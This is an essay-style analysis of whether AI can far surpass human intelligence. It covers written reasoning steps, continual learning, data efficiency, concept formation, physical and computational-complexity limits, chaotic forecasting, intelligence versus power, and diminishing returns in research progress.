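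They then erased the reasoning of publicly available models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. Nobody knows how well the models could do on these problems in a single pass, and part of the drop may occur only because they had learned to answer after reasoning, so the puzzle is cleaner evidence. In both cases, though, the model needed the content of what it had written.

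A model that can in principle follow written steps may still fail to learn a method that works on problems longer than those it was trained on. Under an idealised theory of learning, Kraus and colleagues proved that ordinary transformers with a fixed set of symbols are guaranteed to extend their written reasoning to greater lengths only on problems in TC⁰, which they could already solve without written steps. The guarantee also reaches beyond TC⁰ if each position in the working gets its own label, like a page number, and the model records changes instead of values. In experiments, labels and change records also helped small models with longer problems.

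A transformer's depth thus keeps it below us only if it has to answer immediately, and people can't follow a thousand moves at a glance either. With written steps, a model can in principle do what a patient person can do with paper, but the steps take memory and time. If the 80-layer model wrote a million tokens of reasoning, it would store 330 GB of keys and values by the end. Reading memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, it would need about 25 hours, because it has to reread its weights and the growing store of keys and values for every token.

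### Learning after training ends

People keep learning on the job, whereas developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it. The model can use whatever is in its context window, but it doesn't become more skilled from one session to the next. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and Genewein and colleagues list it among the large open problems in AI. Developers could keep adjusting the weights after release, but an adjustment that helps with a new task can damage what the network learned before.

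A machine that doesn't learn from experience could fall behind a person at a job it starts out doing better. Suppose a model works 60 percent faster than a new employee but never improves, while the employee gets 5 percent faster every month. The employee overtakes it in the tenth month. A benchmark made up of separate tasks would not show this, because the model starts each task with no experience of the earlier ones.

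Developers partly make up for the lack of continual learning by giving models files of notes and tools for searching them. Genewein and colleagues consider useful material in the context window a very powerful way to improve a model's abilities, and human culture also accumulates through written records. But notes take up space in the context window each time the model reads them, and some skills, such as surgery, are hard to write down and require practice. If researchers solve continual learning, machines may surpass human level, because every copy of a model could receive what one copy learned.

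People also learn from far less material than language models do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 50,000 times as many words. Zheng and Meister think that counting everything people see as well adds little. They calculate that even someone who absorbed information at a memory champion's rate, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 GB.

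Zheng and Meister also doubt that people take in much more information unconsciously. In one famous experiment, scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens had learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about two bits. The example is too simple to prove much, since children learn much more from seeing than the slant of lines. Still, nobody has shown that vision makes up for a 50,000-fold difference in words. Inborn assumptions of the kind Chollet describes may explain some of that difference.

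Poor data efficiency matters little where data are plentiful or a machine can make its own, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing itself. It matters more for a rare disease or an unusual company, where there may be only a few cases to learn from. Genewein and colleagues expect that simulations and model-written text could keep a shortage of data from stopping progress, though careless training on a model's own output can make the next model worse. Somebody has to separate good output from bad, which is much harder in most kinds of work than in Go. Another open problem that Genewein and colleagues list is how to score general ability above the human level.

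### Whether machines can form new concepts

Even a machine with ample memory, speed and data might be unable to think of anything fundamentally new. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, calls this possible obstacle the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. They may recombine these concepts brilliantly but be unable to form new ones from raw observation. In that case, anything superhuman about them would come from speed and memory, which is close to what Deutsch says about all minds.

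The report by Genewein and colleagues illustrates the idea with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but on text that includes only the science known before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but no person of that time could have done so either. People needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and observation to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, such as inventing calculus, but nobody has reported results from such a test.

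Lerchner's own paper, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), doesn't fill this gap. It argues that symbols have meaning only for a conscious being that has divided continuous physical processes into distinct states, and that running a program therefore can't create consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a discussion of the argument, stresses that the argument is mainly about machine consciousness. A program could lack consciousness and still find useful new ways to classify things. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) raises the worry about ability without relying on claims about consciousness. It distinguishes combining existing concepts from inventing new basic ones, and calls the shortfall a vocabulary gap.

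Chess provides some evidence against a barrier for computation in general. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to borrow ideas from. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers later found concepts in the program that were new to human experts, and taught them to four top grandmasters. But AlphaZero was given the board, the pieces and the rules, so it never had to decide what to count as an object, which Lerchner thinks requires experience.

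The barrier is supposed to affect language models, so the mathematics of 2026 is a better test of it. A Claude model constructed the operator that settled the invariant subspace problem. Besides the proof about fluid flow, Genewein and colleagues themselves mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can only repeat what people have worked out.

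A defender of the barrier can reply that the model built a new object from old concepts, since people had already defined operators and subspaces and asked the question. That is fair, and the example doesn't show whether a model could have invented the notion of an operator. But most human mathematicians also spend their careers combining concepts that others introduced. If machines can only do this, they may remain below Newton at inventing concepts while surpassing nearly everyone else, and perhaps Newton too, at solving problems.

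Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier might hold a single AI at roughly the level of the median person, while large groups of AIs go much further. AI has already far surpassed that level in mathematics. The barrier could still matter in sciences where the useful concepts are not yet in any text. They think that getting past it there may require a machine to learn by acting on the physical world and observing the results. Experiments would then become the new bottleneck, because finding out whether a new concept in biology is useful may take years of work with living cells.

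## Limits that bind any mind, and what more intelligence buys

Engineers can in principle ease the limits set by memory, speed and architecture. Other limits apply to every mind, whatever its design. If one of these lay just above the best human performance, machines could never far surpass us. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds: the laws of physics, the need to wait for real events, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, the resources that hard computations require, and the theorems of logic.

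### Energy and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* gives it as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

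To compare this with the brain, we need an estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the signals that cross the brain's synapses, roughly 10^13 to 10^15 a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each. That gives a ten-thousandfold range, from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

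The figure of 7 × 10^21 is for bit erasures and 10^15 is for operations, so their ratio doesn't show that physics allows a brain seven million times better than ours. A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers may erase thousands of bits, while a circuit that kept all its intermediate results could in theory erase almost none. The brain may also erase many bits for each operation that a computer would need to imitate it. Carlsmith uses Landauer's bound only as a rough ceiling on the computation needed to match a brain, and to do this he has to assume how many bits each operation erases.

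Machines have plenty of room to improve. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes some 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Machines can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains.

The speed of light limits how large a mind can be if its parts must communicate quickly. Bostrom set a limit of a hundredth of a second for a signal to cross a large biological brain and return. A machine whose signals travelled at the speed of light could be up to 1,500 kilometres wide and still meet that limit.

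### When a faster machine hardly helps

Some problems become so much harder as they grow that speed makes little difference. Suppose a computer can just manage a problem with 50 elements in the time available, and we replace it with one that is a million times faster. How much larger a problem the faster computer can solve depends on how the number of steps required grows with the number of elements, n.

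| Cost grows as | Elements the faster machine can handle |
|---|---|
| n | 50,000,000 |
| n² | 50,000 |
| n³ | 5,000 |
| 2^(n/2) | 90 |
| 2^n | 70 |

In the last row, each added element doubles the computation needed. A million is about 2^20, so the faster machine can handle only about 20 more elements in the same time. A machine a billion times faster could handle about 30 more.

For many important problems, nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. We can quickly check a list of 300 names, but no known method of finding such a group is much faster than trying every possible group. Problems whose solutions we can check quickly form the class NP. Whether we can also solve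 all of them quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP. Most computer scientists think we can't. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime from people or machines, but Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), feels "in my bones" that one is not far away.

AI has recently proved a limit of a similar kind. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is found by choosing one number from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the results for every possible choice. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, is similar, but its minus signs allow shortcuts. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs in November 2026 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications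 it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Other supposed limits have turned out not to exist. 3-SAT is the problem of setting n switches so that every condition on a list holds, with each condition involving three switches. For decades, researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a method whose running time grows slightly more slowly. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that two computer scientists posted an elementary 18-page proof of the same result the following month.

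But the new method won't help anyone solve a puzzle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The method also offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best methods still take roughly 2^n time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

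### Settling for a good answer

Someone planning a delivery route needs a short route, not necessarily the shortest, so a machine might avoid the computation that exact answers require by accepting approximate ones. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answers to certain problems.

In a unique game, we give each point in a network one of several colours. Each rule links two points and fixes the second point's colour for each colour of the first. If all the rules can hold at once, we can solve the game easily by trying each colour for one point and following the rules from there. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the game becomes very hard if a few rules may fail. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can hold from games in which hardly any can, which means this task would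 be at least as hard as every problem in NP.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof settles how well we can approximate many other problems. Suppose we want to seat guests at two tables so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible sit apart, a problem known as Max Cut. Tossing a coin for each guest separates about half the pairs. A 1995 method based on semidefinite programming separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best possible seating. If P differs from NP, the new result implies that no fast method can guarantee even 88 percent for every guest list. The same release included a direct proof for Max Cut that doesn't depend on unique games.

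A superintelligence would face this limit too, but the limit concerns what a method can guarantee for every guest list, including ones designed to defeat it. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often do far better in practice than such worst cases suggest. By 2006, researchers had found the shortest tour through 85,900 points, although the best general guarantee would have been useless at that size. Fortnow thinks that even if P differs from NP, neural networks and programs for solving SAT may work well on the problems we care about.

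Cryptography is an exception, because its designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases. Even a mind far above ours might be unable to break a good cipher, but nobody has proved that any widely used cipher is secure in this way. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that even a proof that P equals NP might not break one, since the method it supplied could be too slow to use.

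Quantum computers don't remove these limits. For a search with no structure to exploit, they can reduce the number of steps from 2^n to about 2^(n/2), but no further. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another AI proof, which rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about huge amounts of random data.

### Questions that no method can settle

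Gödel proved that every consistent set of axioms a computer could apply misses some truths of arithmetic, and Turing proved that no general test can tell whether a program will stop. Such a test would settle Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We could write a program that searches for an exception and stops if it finds one, then use the test to find out whether the program ever stops.

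Gödel's and Turing's theorems imply that no machine can answer every mathematical question. People can't either, and neither theorem limits machines to roughly the questions people can answer. A machine could settle Goldbach's conjecture and thousands of other problems without contradicting either theorem.

### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the errors in our measurements of the weather double every two days. Making the measurements twice as accurate would then keep the forecast useful for two more days, and making them a million times as accurate would add only 40 days. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in its smallest eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this puts a fixed limit on weather forecasts. Meteorologists usually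 place that limit, which no amount of intelligence would get around, at about two weeks.

Forecasters were still well below that limit when AI models arrived. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that a Google DeepMind model now predicts hurricanes three days ahead as accurately, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The storms are no less chaotic than before, so the extra day came from better use of the available data.

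More intelligence may do less to improve forecasts of elections and wars. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't forecast such events meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams. They will be right if chance decides enough of the outcome. For example, if the best possible use of the evidence would predict 75 percent of elections correctly, and a trained team already predicts 72 percent, more intelligence could add at most three percentage points.

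A small advantage can be worth a great deal to someone who can use it often. A European roulette wheel gives the casino an edge of only 2.7 percent on each bet, but over many bets that edge earns casinos large profits. A machine that traded in thousands of markets could make a fortune even if it predicted each one only slightly better than a good analyst.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Our brains are much like those of Stone Age people, yet we can do far more because we have better knowledge and tools. They infer that human abilities aren't fixed by biology and that people who use AI will become more powerful too. They think human limitations leave AI much room to pull ahead in chess, but in few real-world tasks.

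The distinction between intelligence and power matters for judging how dangerous a machine would be. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell has little power, and people can refuse to give a machine money, laboratories or control of weapons. But a machine with little power could still be more intelligent than us. If people can match the machine only by using it, it has still surpassed them by Good's standard. Genewein and colleagues also expect AI systems to benefit more than people do from faster computers, so sharing the same tools wouldn't keep people level with them.

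Their claim that some fields leave little room above the best people is harder to defend after the mathematics of 2026. Mathematics could have seemed to be one of those fields when they made the claim. The claim remains plausible for persuasion and for running a company, where a good result depends partly on what other people decide to do.

### Whether progress gets harder

Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, machines might take a very long time to reach it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvements in intelligence bring diminishing returns. One of his reasons is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly.

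Whether this counts as slow progress depends partly on the scale. Suppose every doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's Elo rating. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing power, would add 600 points. Because Elo ratings are logarithmic, that lead means an expected score of 97 out of 100 against the old version, or odds of about 32 to 1. The odds still grow more slowly than the computing power, so Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, but the returns diminish much less than they appear to on the rating scale. And a program that improves slowly can still end up far above every person, as chess programs did.

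His argument is therefore strongest against Chalmers's third premise, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. The best data on this come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

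These figures don't settle whether AI progress will speed up, because AI could also increase the number of researchers. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each doubling needed about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling of chip density let us run twice as many of them, the workforce would double each time while the work grew by 15 percent. Each doubling would then take only about 57 percent as long as the last. If the first took two years, the second would take 14 months and the third eight.

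In a field where each doubling makes the next one four times as hard, the same doubling of the workforce would still leave each step taking twice as long as the last, and ten steps would take more than 2,000 years. Genewein and colleagues also describe research effort and difficulty growing together, and warn that it is hard to tell early on which is growing faster. Even in the favourable case, the steps can't keep getting shorter forever, because researchers have to wait for factories and experiments, and chips will eventually reach physical limits.

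Some evidence suggests that AI research is currently in the favourable case. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI. The finding covers one year at one company, and spending on computers was also growing at the time. Williams, a philosopher who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, thinks arguments like Thorstad's show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect, not that machines will stop at our level.

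### How close people already are

On a few narrow problems, people had come close to the limit before machines worked on them. If P differs from NP, the 1995 method for Max Cut offers the best possible guarantee. The fast Fourier transform, which computers have used since the 1960s to break signals into frequencies, needs about N log N steps for N measurements. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has now proved that the true minimum grows roughly as N times the square root of log N. For a million measurements, that is four to five times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI also found the exact minimum rate at which the number of steps needed to multiply large grids of numbers must grow, and the best earlier methods were not far above it.

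These cases are evidence that human work can approach a limit that binds any mind. But in each case many people worked for years on a single, precisely defined task. A machine that found such methods in an afternoon would be a far better mathematician than we are, even if its methods were only slightly better than ours.

No known limit caps intelligence as a whole near the human level. The physical limits leave room for far more computation than a brain can do, and the limits of logic and complexity don't depend on anything about humans. AIXI, a theoretical optimum, is also much too general to mark our level as special. Genewein and colleagues concede that we can learn little from these limits about whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing. That depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows yet.
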